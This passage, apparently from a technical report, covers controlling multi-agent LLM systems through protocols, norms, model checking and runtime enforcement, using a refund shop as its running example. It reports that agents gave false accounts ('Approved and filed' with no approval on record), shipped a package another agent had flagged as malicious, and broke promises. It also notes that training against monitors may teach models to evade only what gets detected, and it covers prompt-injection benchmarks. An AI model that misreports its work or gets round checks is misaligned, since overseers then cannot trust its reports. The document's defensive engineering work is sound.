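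A better reply to the objection is that only consequential decisions need fixed control. In the shop, these are making payments, issuing store credit and recording approvals. The model can handle everything else, including the unforeseen exchange. Refunding the difference would still have to meet the same conditions as any other payment. This approach keeps most of the benefit of better models and requires far fewer rules.

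Consequential decisions are hard to identify. If the service agent promises a customer a refund in writing, the shop may have to honour the promise, even though the agent has moved no money. The team would have to review its list whenever it gave an agent a new tool or a new task.

Language models can help write the rules. For the tests in *Beyond IVR*, a model drafted ten procedures in under an hour. Five contact-centre workers reviewed each procedure, and only four procedures passed every check by all five workers. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a production system that extracts fixed workflows from successful agent runs. These workflows need no model at runtime, whereas the agents use 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. This could save the shop money on routine refunds, but successful runs only show how the agents handled the cases they met. If no customer had yet tried to split a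 refund, the extracted workflow might not prevent it, so the shop would still have to write R1 and R2 itself.

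## Defining how agents communicate and which rules bind them

The shop's three agents depend on one another's messages, however the shop divides decisions between models and programs. The payment agent doesn't inspect the torn coat, so it relies on the warehouse agent to report the return and on the manager to approve the amount. Even a payment agent that works perfectly by itself can pay the wrong refund if one of those messages is false, late or ambiguous.

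### A taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five agent frameworks without a prepared list of failures and grouped the failures they found into 14 kinds. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions until they agreed. Their final Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, whose kappa against the experts was 0.77, then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

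| Category | Share | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing context (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Between agents | 32% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
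| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of all runs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) found at least one failure between agents in 53% of the runs in the same data.

The middle category is broader than its name suggests. Its largest entry is acting against stated reasoning, which an agent working alone can also do. Without that entry, failures between agents would make up about 19% of the total.

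Cemri and colleagues argue that better message formats won't fix these failures, because they occur even when agents in one framework write to each other freely. They blame a weak "theory of mind", meaning that agents misjudge what information other agents have and need. In one example, a phone agent doesn't tell a supervisor agent which format a username must have, the supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. A more perceptive agent might have asked, but a login form that stated the format would also have prevented the failure, without either agent having to infer what the other knew.

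*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) tried to turn traces with this label into questions about what another agent knew. In the first inventory of 423 traces, 258 involved a problem-solving agent and a partner that only ran code, so the solver had no colleague whose knowledge it could misjudge. In a later pass over 242 traces from other frameworks, only 39 yielded a clear question. The criteria were strict, so 39 is probably an undercount, but most of these failures may still have more ordinary causes than a lack of social understanding.

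### What later studies found

Later work supports the general picture but not the exact proportions. By one estimate, about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another is misunderstood. At that rate, a refund case with four handoffs would have a 22% chance of containing a misunderstanding. The estimate assumes that failures become more common as handoffs increase, but the data show this clearly for only one framework.

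*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failures from public GitHub projects and found that 63% were of types that MAST doesn't include. Problems with tools, interfaces and infrastructure were prominent. Developers may be more likely to report a crash than a misunderstanding between agents, so the sample doesn't show which is more common. Causes of failure also depend on the task. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that consult a stronger model and found that ignored advice was a prominent cause in programming but less so in customer service.

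Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied multi-round debates in which several agents discuss a question. Even among 500 successful debates, 91% contained an error. Groups that failed were much less likely to recover from errors, and they kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of debates, compared with 8% for successful groups. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. The debaters were open-weight models, many of them small, but the result suggests that the payment agent should look up the return in a database rather than discuss it with more agents.

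Extra agents can make results worse. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same program. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate, partly because agents broke explicit promises about what they would change.

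*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the shop's problem, and it uses newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents had private documents and represented different people or organisations. They found no case where an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed" although its colleague had found no record of an approval. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it.

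Both incidents resemble a breach of R1. The researchers used automatic tagging for much of the analysis and may have missed some checks. They also make no claim about how often each failure occurs. But the shop should assume that its payment agent will accept a false message as true.

### The critique from multi-agent research

In their NeurIPS position paper *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that most systems sold as "multi-agent" lack the properties that the term implied in older multi-agent research. They criticise the agents' social behaviour, environments and coordination, as well as the way researchers study emergent behaviour.

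They say that developers train models to answer users, not to work with other agents, so agents cooperate only when a workflow makes them. As evidence, they cite a figure of 37% for failures between agents, from an earlier version of MAST. The newer study supports their claim better, because its agents often contacted nobody, even with a directory of colleagues, unless the task named the documents that others held.

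The criticism of environments applies less to current systems. After surveying about 110 papers, La Malfa and colleagues found that most environments consisted of text and assumed that every agent was a language model. Current coding agents work on real files, with terminals and tests that exist independently of the agents. La Malfa and colleagues also argue that an environment containing language models can't be fully deterministic, which leaves little control over procedures that must be safe. This is overstated, because the shop's payment program can apply the same check every time, however unpredictable the requests are.

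Their criticism of coordination concerns asynchronous work, in which agents act at the same time instead of taking turns. They found only 22 works that modelled or discussed it, although a reading list they cite has more than 1,400 articles on such systems. Newer test systems let agents work and exchange messages simultaneously, and the expected problems have appeared. Khatua and colleagues saw messages arrive too late to affect decisions, and Shekkizhar and colleagues saw lead agents submit work before the other agents had replied.

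The paper's last criticism is that researchers describe surprising group behaviour without measuring it. Few of the more than 60 papers it reviews define a clear metric. The lack of metrics matters for simulated societies but hardly at all for three agents with fixed duties.

La Malfa and colleagues also present an opposing view that a central program can coordinate the agents well enough. This is probably right if the agents all belong to one shop, but the program would still have to interpret their messages.

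### Message types, sequences and commitments

Multi-agent researchers began by labelling each message with its purpose. KQML, a language from the early 1990s, has message types such as "ask" and "tell" (*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026). A later standard, FIPA ACL, gave messages a formal structure and meaning. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives an example of why the type can matter. Someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should check its own records, but it might instead ask the visitor and say who wants to know. Separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out" would prevent this.

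A protocol then specifies how messages fit together. One way is to fix their order with a diagram or a state machine. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) describes HAPN, a graphical language from Winikoff and colleagues in which one state machine can contain others. For the shop, such a protocol might require confirmation of the return, then the manager's approval, then the payment. People can read it easily and programs can check it. But it would forbid the manager from approving while the coat is still in the post, even though early approval does no harm. The designer could add a branch for that case, but the number of branches grows quickly as more steps become independent.

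Social commitments leave the order open and state what one party owes another. Researchers write a commitment with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

When the service agent accepts a claim, it could create the commitment C(shop, customer, coat returned, refund paid within 14 days). Once the coat arrives, the shop owes the refund unconditionally. The shop fulfils the commitment by paying and violates it if it hasn't paid within 14 days. This gives the acceptance message an exact meaning, even when the agent writes it in ordinary prose.

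However, a commitment doesn't prevent anything, so it can't secure R1. The parties may also disagree about what they owe. If the customer has proof of delivery but the payment agent hasn't heard from the warehouse, only the customer thinks the refund is due. *Tosca* (2017) generates protocols that keep the parties' views of a commitment aligned. It builds on a language called BSPL.

### A protocol based on information

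Munindar Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, in 2011. It specifies what an agent must know before it can send a message, and otherwise leaves the order open. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, illustrate it with a purchase, where a seller can't quote a price before it knows the item. Each piece of information in a message has one of three labels:

- `in`: the sender must already know the value.
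- `out`: the sender must not know the value yet, and supplies it with this message.
- `nil`: the sender must not know the value, and doesn't supply it.

The word `key` marks the information that identifies one case. Within a case, every other item can have only one value. A protocol for refunds above 200 euros could look like this:

```
LargeRefund {
  roles Service, Warehouse, Manager, Payment, Bank
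  parameters out order key, out amount, out outcome

  Service -> Payment:   Request[out order key, out amount]
  Service -> Warehouse: Check[in order key, in amount]
  Service -> Manager:   Ask[in order key, in amount]
  Warehouse -> Payment: Confirm[in order key, out returned]
  Manager -> Payment:   Approve[in order key, in amount, out approval]
  Payment -> Bank:      Pay[in order key, in amount, in returned,
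                            in approval, out outcome]
  Payment -> Service:   Refuse[in order key, in amount, out outcome]
}
```

`Pay` requires an approval, which only the manager's `Approve` message can supply. Each order has a single amount, so an approval of 250 euros can't support a payment of 260. `Pay` and `Refuse` both set the order's outcome, which can be set only once, so after sending either message, the payment agent can't send the other or pay again. *Langshaw* (2026) shows the same mechanism in a protocol where a buyer can accept or reject an offer but not both.

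`Request` must come first. `Check` then leads to `Confirm`, and `Ask` leads to `Approve`, but the two pairs can overlap in any way. This allows six orders of messages that end in payment. Some examples show where the limits are:

| Order of messages | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request, Check, Confirm, Ask, Approve, Pay | Yes | The payment agent knows everything it needs |
| Request, Ask, Approve, Check, Confirm, Pay | Yes | The manager may approve before the coat arrives |
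| Request, Refuse | Yes | A refusal needs only the order and the amount |
| Request, Check, Confirm, Pay | No | The payment agent has no approval |
| Request, Check, Ask, Approve, Confirm, Pay, Pay | No | The order already has an outcome |
| Request, Refuse, Check, Ask, Approve, Confirm, Pay | No | The shop has already refused |

Because `Refuse` needs so little, the shop's program can still send a refusal on day 13 if the manager or the warehouse hasn't answered. The program would have to send the refusal in the payment role and share that role's record of messages, because two copies of the payment agent with separate records could both pay.

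Kiko is a programming model that applies such protocols at runtime. A generic program called an adapter works out which messages an agent may send and offers them as partly completed forms. The agent's code fills in the rest, and the adapter checks the result before sending it. If the code tries to both buy and reject in the same purchase, the adapter sends neither message. Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way comply with their protocols.

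Their examples use Python functions to fill in the forms, but a language model could do it instead. Without an approval, the shop's payment agent would have a form for `Refuse` but not for `Pay`. A model given only that form may refuse a valid claim when it should wait. The shop would need to test for that, perhaps after adding an explicit option to do nothing.

The protocol constrains which information an agent has but not how large a number is, so another program must decide which refunds exceed 200 euros. If smaller refunds use a separate protocol, both protocols must record outcomes under the same order number, or an agent could still split a large refund into smaller ones.

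Values in BSPL never change, so the manager can't withdraw an approval by changing it. The designer could add a `Withdraw` message and label the withdrawal `nil` in `Pay`, but the payment agent might pay before that message arrives. If the order number is the key, a customer also can't correct a claim from 260 to 250 euros. Giving each request its own number would allow corrections, but then the shop could pay two requests for the same order and break R2.

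*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) compares BSPL to an assembly language, because designers have to express every rule through these low-level labels. BSPL also doesn't separate information that gives a message its meaning from information that only coordinates the agents. Langshaw is a newer language in which designers specify actions and who may decide each piece of information, and a program translates their specification into BSPL. Neither language can verify whether the warehouse agent had a scan of the coat when it sent `Confirm`.

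### What MCP and A2A leave open

Two industry standards cover much of the practical work of connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation.

An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. As *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, such interfaces let a model fill in fields instead of guessing the syntax. The harness can use the schema to check that a payment call contains an order number and an amount, but not whether the shop owes that customer any money.

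In A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. The standard also defines message formats and task states, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. If the warehouse agent's task is "completed", the payment agent can tell that the work has ended, but it has to read the content to find out whether the coat arrived. The standard doesn't define what the shop then has to do.

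Shekkizhar and colleagues tested how much the connection itself matters by replacing A2A with a direct relay, and the outcomes did not change systematically. They recommend adding structured fields for what an agent can do, where its information comes from and what it may disclose, which would address part of the gap. BSPL could address another part. A builder can use both the standards and the older protocols because they do different jobs. For example, the shop could send the BSPL `Approve` message inside an A2A message.

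### Norms, roles and institutions

A protocol defines which messages are valid, but a system also needs rules for who may approve a refund and what happens if nobody does. Multi-agent researchers express such rules as norms, which are obligations, permissions or prohibitions attached to a role. An institution is a set of roles and norms that gives certain actions an official effect. In the shop, the words "I approve" count as an approval only when the manager says them. In the software release that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, the security agent had a role but no authority, so its objection had no effect.

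Moise is a language for writing down such an organisation. It is part of JaCaMo, which also includes Jason for programming the agents and CArtAgO for their shared environment. A Moise specification has three parts:

- The structure lists the roles and who can hold them. The shop might allow exactly one manager at a time and forbid any agent from being both manager and payment agent.
- The functional part divides a goal into smaller ones and groups these into missions. Settling a refund would include missions for confirming the return, deciding on approval, and paying or refusing.
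- The norms connect roles to missions. The manager might be obliged to take on the approval mission and decide within five days.

Evidence that roles help language-model agents is mixed. Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect from giving debating agents explicit roles. Cemri and colleagues had more success with ChatDev, a simulated software company in which a product officer sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%. They describe this both as a change to the workflow and as a better description of the roles, so it's unclear which helped. A role that determines which tools an agent can use changes what the agent can do, rather than only instructing it through a prompt.

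Designers can treat a norm in two ways. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement allows the violation, detects it and then applies a sanction or another response. The shop needs both:

| Rule | Treatment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | Regimentation | The payment program rejects the payment |
| The manager decides within five days | Enforcement | A monitor notices the missed deadline and passes the case to a deputy |
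| The service agent promises no refund before a decision | Enforcement | Staff review a sample of messages and, after a violation, approve all the agent's replies |

Regimentation suits R1 and R2 because the conditions are exact and mistakes cost money. No program can make the manager decide, so the deadline needs enforcement instead. The rule about promises depends on the meaning of free text, so a filter would miss some promises and block some harmless replies.

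Dignum and Dignum caution against treating all norms as fixed constraints. They argue that a norm matters most when someone has a good reason to break it, as when a driver speeds to get a woman in labour to hospital. A strict block prevents such exceptions. If a court ordered the shop to pay a large refund while the manager was too ill to approve it, the shop could let an agent judge whether to make an exception, but a fraudster would soon claim to have a court order too. Having a deputy who can approve refunds would solve the problem without weakening R1.

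### Sanctions for a language model

A sanction normally works because an agent expects it and wants to avoid it. A programmer can write an agent that weighs a fine against the benefit of breaking a rule, but the shop's language-model agents have no money to lose, and usually no memory of earlier cases unless the harness supplies one. Dignum and Dignum note that most agentic systems treat each interaction as separate, so agents can't build a reputation either.

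The team could write in the prompt that the service agent will be shut down if it makes a false promise. This might change its behaviour, but the threat is just another instruction, and the team would have to measure its effect. Developers could also penalise violations during training, which changes how later versions behave but may teach them to avoid only the violations that the monitor detects.

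Sanctions are more dependable when they limit what an agent can do. If a shop requires a person to approve its service agent's replies after a violation, later customers are safer whether or not the sanction changes the model's behavior. Sanctions can also apply to a person or company. If a supplier's agent misses a deadline, a contract can make the supplier pay, which gives the supplier a reason to fix its agent.

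Some rules remove the benefit of misconduct, so nobody has to detect it. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran sealed-bid auctions in which the highest authorised bid won regardless of what the agents told each other, and honest bidders beat deceptive ones. Multi-agent researchers call this approach mechanism design. It suits markets better than the refund shop, where R1 and R2 already make the worst violations impossible.

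### The case for inheriting these ideas

Dignum and Dignum think builders of agentic systems should adopt much more of this tradition. They list ten concepts, including BDI agents, protocols, norms, negotiation and trust, and judge most of them absent or rudimentary in current systems. Their main argument is that language models are hard to predict. For example, a model that books sensible flights for one conference may choose an early return for the next because the ticket is on sale. They consider a wrong action worse than no action, because other agents may build on the mistake before anyone notices, and someone then has to undo the whole chain. They would therefore start with a conventional agent and use language models for specific parts of its work.

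The argument about chains of errors is strong, and the finding that agents don't check one another's claims supports it. Other parts of the paper are weaker. It offers examples but no experiments, and some of its claims about what models can't do are too broad. For instance, it calls agentic AI notoriously weak at argumentation from causes without testing any model. The authors also admit that their field has failed to communicate its work and put it to use.

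A more basic objection is that protocols don't suit open-ended work, just as handwritten plans don't cover unforeseen requests. Coding agents, for example, can't know in advance what they'll need to discuss. La Malfa and colleagues mention other researchers' compromise, in which agents use natural language for first contact and errors, and structured messages for routine exchanges.

The shop can instead divide messages by their consequences, as it does with decisions. The agents can discuss the coat in free text, while `Approve`, `Confirm` and `Pay` follow the protocol. `Confirm` could include a note such as "looks fine", as long as no payment depends on the note. This division is harder for the coding agents in CooperBench, because almost any message about planned changes may turn out to be important. A commitment to leave certain files alone would be easy to write down and check automatically,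 but a promise to keep two designs compatible would not.

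## Checking the design before deployment

A protocol can require the manager's approval before a payment, but a developer may leave a path that skips approval, such as a branch that retries a failed payment. Tests catch this only if a test request happens to take that path. Model checking searches every path through a design, and a team can do it before running any agents.

### Model checking by hand

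A model checker needs a precise description of the system and a requirement, usually in temporal logic. The "model" here is that description, not a language model. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that the checker explores all possible executions. It either confirms that the requirement always holds or returns a counterexample, a trace from the start to a state that breaks the requirement.

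The method is simple enough to run by hand. Suppose a customer requests a 260-euro refund for one order. The warehouse can confirm the return and the manager can approve the refund, and either can happen first. The developer programmed the payment agent to pay once the warehouse confirms the return, but forgot to require the manager's approval.

| State | Return confirmed | Refund approved | Money paid | Possible next states | R1 |
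|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 2 (warehouse confirms), 3 (manager approves) | Met |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 4 (manager approves), 5 (agent pays) | Met |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 4 (warehouse confirms) | Met |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 6 (agent pays) | Met |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 6 (manager approves) | Broken |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | See below |

The checker starts in state 1 and adds states 2 and 3, which are one event away. From state 2 it reaches states 4 and 5, and state 5 breaks R1. The checker has stored how it reached each state, so it can trace the path back to state 1 and print the counterexample, in which the warehouse confirms the return and then the agent pays 260 euros.

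One path to state 6 goes through state 5, where the approval came too late. Testing every state along the path catches this. Testing only state 6 would miss it, because by then the shop has both an approval and a payment.

If the developer adds the missing condition, the agent can't pay in state 2, so state 5 becomes unreachable. The five remaining states all meet R1, which proves that the design satisfies the rule.

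A second fault is harder to notice because few testers would think to try the sequence that exposes it. Suppose the agent checks the approval in one step and pays in the next, and the manager can withdraw the approval at any time before payment. The shortest counterexample now has five events: the warehouse confirms, the manager approves, the agent checks the approval, the manager withdraws it, and the agent pays.

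The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents and refunds. Five agents with 20 states each have up to 20^5, or 3.2 million, joint states, and a sixth agent raises the maximum to 64 million. Ten separate refunds with six states each have 6^10, or about 60 million, joint states.

Designers keep the search manageable by leaving out details. If refunds on different orders don't affect each other, the shop can check R1 for a single order. For R2, the description has to include at least two requests for the same order, or the checker can't find a double payment.

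The checker can't examine anything the designer leaves out of the description. For example, a description that omits store credit would pass even if the real agent could issue it freely. Writing descriptions is also hard to automate. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to turn 400 Python programs into descriptions for a model checker and found significant limitations.

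### What a BDI agent believes

Checking the program itself avoids the risk that its description is wrong. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) does this for BDI agents with a tool called AJPF. It runs the agent's program on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier choice and try another, until it has tried them all. The paper's example agents are written in Gwendolen, a language similar to Jason.

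An agent's choices also depend on what its sensors and messages report. Instead of simulating the world in detail, the researchers give the agent every possible combination of reports. They then prove statements about what it does given its beliefs. For the shop, these two statements would be easy to confuse:

- The agent pays 260 euros only if the manager has approved the refund.
- The agent pays 260 euros only if it believes that the manager has approved the refund.

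AJPF could prove the statement about belief. It can't prove the other one, because the agent may have received a false report.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the gap with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still.

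They state such assumptions separately so that users can see them, whereas in a detailed simulation the assumptions may be hidden in the code. This helps anyone who has to decide whether to accept a system. In the shop, for example, the assumption would be that the agent believes an approval exists only when the manager has recorded one, and an auditor could examine how approvals enter the database.

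Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven lead vehicle. Among other properties, they proved that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon unless it believes that the leader has agreed, which resembles R1. The proof covers the same agent code that controlled the vehicles in simulation.

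The agent verification took about 12 hours. AJPF can't check timing properties, and checking a whole platoon with it was infeasible. The researchers therefore wrote a simpler description of a leader and three followers for another model checker, Uppaal. Uppaal took under three seconds to verify properties such as a joining time of between 50 and 90 seconds.

They also wanted the agent to handle communication delays, but adding the two procedures for this made the search so large that AJPF couldn't verify any property. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about road space and still described AJPF as resource-heavy. The method therefore seems best suited to small programs that make a few important decisions, such as whether to pay a refund.

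### Workflow graphs

Few developers of language-model agents write BDI programs, but many use frameworks that represent the work as a graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, so developers don't have to write a separate description.

Agentproof checks for structural defects, such as steps with no way out and loops that never end. In one example, an email agent drafts replies to ordinary messages, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step. Agentproof prints the path to the point where the work gets stuck. The structural checks take about a tenth of a second for a graph with 5,000 steps, while the test workflows had only 5 to 12.

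Of the 18 workflows the researchers tested, 5 had structural defects and 10 had no step for human approval. The paper reports these as 27% and 55%, though the fractions round to 28% and 56%. These figures don't show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose.

The human approval figure is also less alarming than it looks, because some of the ten workflows did low-risk work that may not need approval. The paper counts one of the ten as a false alarm and excludes the arguable cases to get a precision of 75%, which implies only three clear violations.

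The basic approval check only tests whether a human step exists somewhere in the graph. R1 requires the stricter version, which removes all human steps and tests whether the workflow can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, some path bypasses the manager. This would catch a retry branch that skips approval.

The shop would have to prepare its workflow for this check. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a step called `manager_approval` as a language-model step. It also ignores the conditions on branches, so it would report a violation where the shop lets refunds of up to 200 euros go straight to payment. Separate tools for small and large payments would solve this, provided the small-payment tool itself rejects anything above 200 euros.

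Agentproof also has a language for rules about the order of events, but the language has no direct way to require approval before a payment. For example, the paper's sample rule for software releases requires approval only between one deployment and the next, so an agent could deploy once without any approval and not break the rule. All 15 of the researchers' sample rules fit the language, but the researchers acknowledge that they both designed the language and chose the rules.

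### A policy proved in advance

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from researchers at Google that verifies code before an agent runs, then uses that code to check the agent's actions during the run. Given a rule in ordinary language, a language model writes a short Python function that checks whether an action is allowed, together with the conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The system resolves ambiguities, with the user's help if available, and runs automatically generated tests. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error report to revise the code.

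For R1, the main condition would be that the function allows a payment above 200 euros only if the approved order and amount equal the requested ones. A proof would cover every order and amount, including untested ones.

With VeriGuard, no attack in Agent Security Bench succeeded against any of the four models tested. The benchmark includes prompt injection and attacks that plant false memories. Without a defence, 52% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models.

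These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof, because a language model that judged each action directly, without a verified function, also stopped every attack. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification. VeriGuard had a clearer advantage in task completion. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40% with the language-model judge.

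When the system responded to a violation only by telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan, about 12% of attacks still succeeded. To stop them, the system also had to block the tool call that broke the rule.

In a test of whether web agents follow rules about what each user may do, VeriGuard made the right decision in 95% to 97% of cases. A proof that the function meets its conditions can't prevent wrong decisions if the conditions are wrong or the function receives false data. The user therefore has to check the conditions that the language model wrote.

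False inputs are the more serious risk for the shop. VeriGuard uses a language model during the run to extract the function's inputs from the agent's text. As with ChatBDI, that model might record a customer's words as an approval, and the function would then allow the payment even though it works as designed. The shop should read approvals from its database, and the order and amount from the payment call.

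### A model that may return anything

Nobody can yet list everything a language model might do in response to a customer's message, but a proof of R1 doesn't need such a list if it assumes the model could produce any output.

Suppose every payment goes through a program that looks up the approval and pays in one indivisible step. Suppose also that nothing else can move money and that only the manager can record approvals. The claim to prove is that every payment above 200 euros has a matching earlier approval. It is true at the start, when the shop has made no payments. After that, the model can do one of four things:

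- It writes text or calls another tool. This adds no payment, so the claim stays true.
- It requests a payment of up to 200 euros. The claim doesn't concern such payments.
- It requests a larger payment without a matching approval. The program refuses, and nothing changes.
- It requests a larger payment with a matching approval. The program pays, and the new payment has its earlier approval.

Each output therefore leaves the claim true, so it stays true after any number of outputs. The argument doesn't depend on the prompt, the model's training or the customer's message. It holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

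AJPF's method similarly allows for every possible report. If a language model translates customers' messages into beliefs for a BDI agent, the proof can treat the model as one more unreliable sensor. Agentproof likewise assumes that the workflow may take any branch.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this approach to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The paper treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, and its main assumption is that the surrounding program intercepts every tool call. With ten permitted kinds of action, one symbol for everything else, and up to eight calls, a computer has to check at most 11^8 sequences, or about 214 million. The argument for R1 does not limit the number of calls.

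Metere's property is weaker than R1, though, because it only rules out kinds of action that a skill hasn't declared. The payment agent would declare payments, so an unapproved payment of 260 euros would satisfy the property.

This approach suits safety properties such as R1, but it can't establish R3, because a model that may return anything may also never answer. Metere says this freedom to refuse is the one gap the three proposed methods leave. So the shop still needs the ordinary program that sends a refusal on day 13.

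Other researchers do make assumptions about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes that a language-model step can produce the required result whenever it receives the inputs it needs, and the tool checks whether earlier steps supply those inputs. It could find that no step asks the warehouse to confirm a return, but it would miss a model's mistake in checking an approval, because it assumes that the step works once the inputs are there.

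*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) examines a model's actual choices instead. Its tool describes each state of a small task in a prompt, records the model's action and explores only the states that action can lead to. A shop would need a prompt for every message a customer might write, and would need to repeat the check whenever the model changed.

### Plans made during the run

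Model checking works best on a finite design that a team knows in advance, but many agents plan as they go. Some frameworks can add agents or change the graph during a run, after which Agentproof's results may no longer hold. Xavier and colleagues suggest checking the graph again after each change, which should be practical because the check takes a fraction of a second.

Checking the graph would not help much with a plain agent loop. The graph is small and never changes, but it lets the model call any tool after any other. A checker would report that the agent can pay before the manager approves, which would be correct unless the payment tool itself checks for approval.

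The proof about the payment program still holds because it doesn't depend on the plan, but it doesn't show whether the agent does its job. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task.

### Evidence for a regulator

An aircraft or a medical robot needs approval from an independent body, whereas a shop can decide for itself what evidence is enough to deploy a system. Fisher and colleagues argue that existing standards are poorly suited to systems that make their own decisions. They are often written on the assumption that engineers can list every hazard beforehand and that the list won't change during the system's life. They also rely on people to interpret them sensibly.

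Regulators would therefore have to spell out what a person would find obvious. A manager doesn't need to tell a clerk not to refund the same order twice, but the shop had to write R2 to tell its agents this. A regulator should also say how much useful work it expects. In one of Fisher and colleagues' examples, an air traffic control system could prevent all conflicts by grounding every plane, but it would then do no useful work, like a refund system that refuses everyone.

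One proposal is to start from how people get a licence for the job the system will do. The assessment has to change, because a program could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. A regulator could test the program in realistic situations or ask for a proof that certain properties always hold.

The evidence engineers need depends on the kind of decision the system makes. Fisher and colleagues separate automatic reactions, decisions that follow rules, and decisions based on principles when no rule fits or a rule may need breaking. Engineers can verify a program's priorities if it states them explicitly; otherwise they have to test its behaviour in difficult cases. The shop could therefore prove R1 and R2, but could only test whether its service agent treats an unusual complaint fairly.

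Work on such evidence has continued. Winikoff points to Dennis and Fisher's 2023 book, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for decisions that need verification. It also proposes translating the verified properties back into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them against the requirements.

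Metere suggests that each skill should carry its own evidence, which the program running the agent can recheck without trusting whoever produced it. Skills with stronger evidence would need human approval less often. These are researchers' proposals, not regulations.

A regulator would also need to know how long the evidence remains valid. Unlike test results, the proof of R1 still holds after someone replaces the model or edits the prompt. It remains valid until someone changes the payment program or one of the proof's assumptions stops being true.

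## Blocking forbidden actions while the system runs

The proof of R1 assumes that a program stands between the model and the bank and can refuse a payment. A monitor alone reads the trace as events arrive and reports whether the specification still holds. It can't refuse a payment, so it might report an unapproved refund of 260 euros only after the money has gone. The monitor becomes a gate when the harness holds each payment request until the monitor returns a verdict, then carries out the request or drops it. Researchers call this runtime enforcement.

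A team can easily believe that its monitors can block an action when they can only observe it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a program that connects monitors to agents through LangGraph, MCP and A2A. A developer can set it either to hold an MCP tool call until the monitors answer or only to send them a copy of the call. The monitors receive an event generated before the call in both cases, but they can stop the call only if AgenticRV is holding it.

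### Rules with a trigger, conditions and a response

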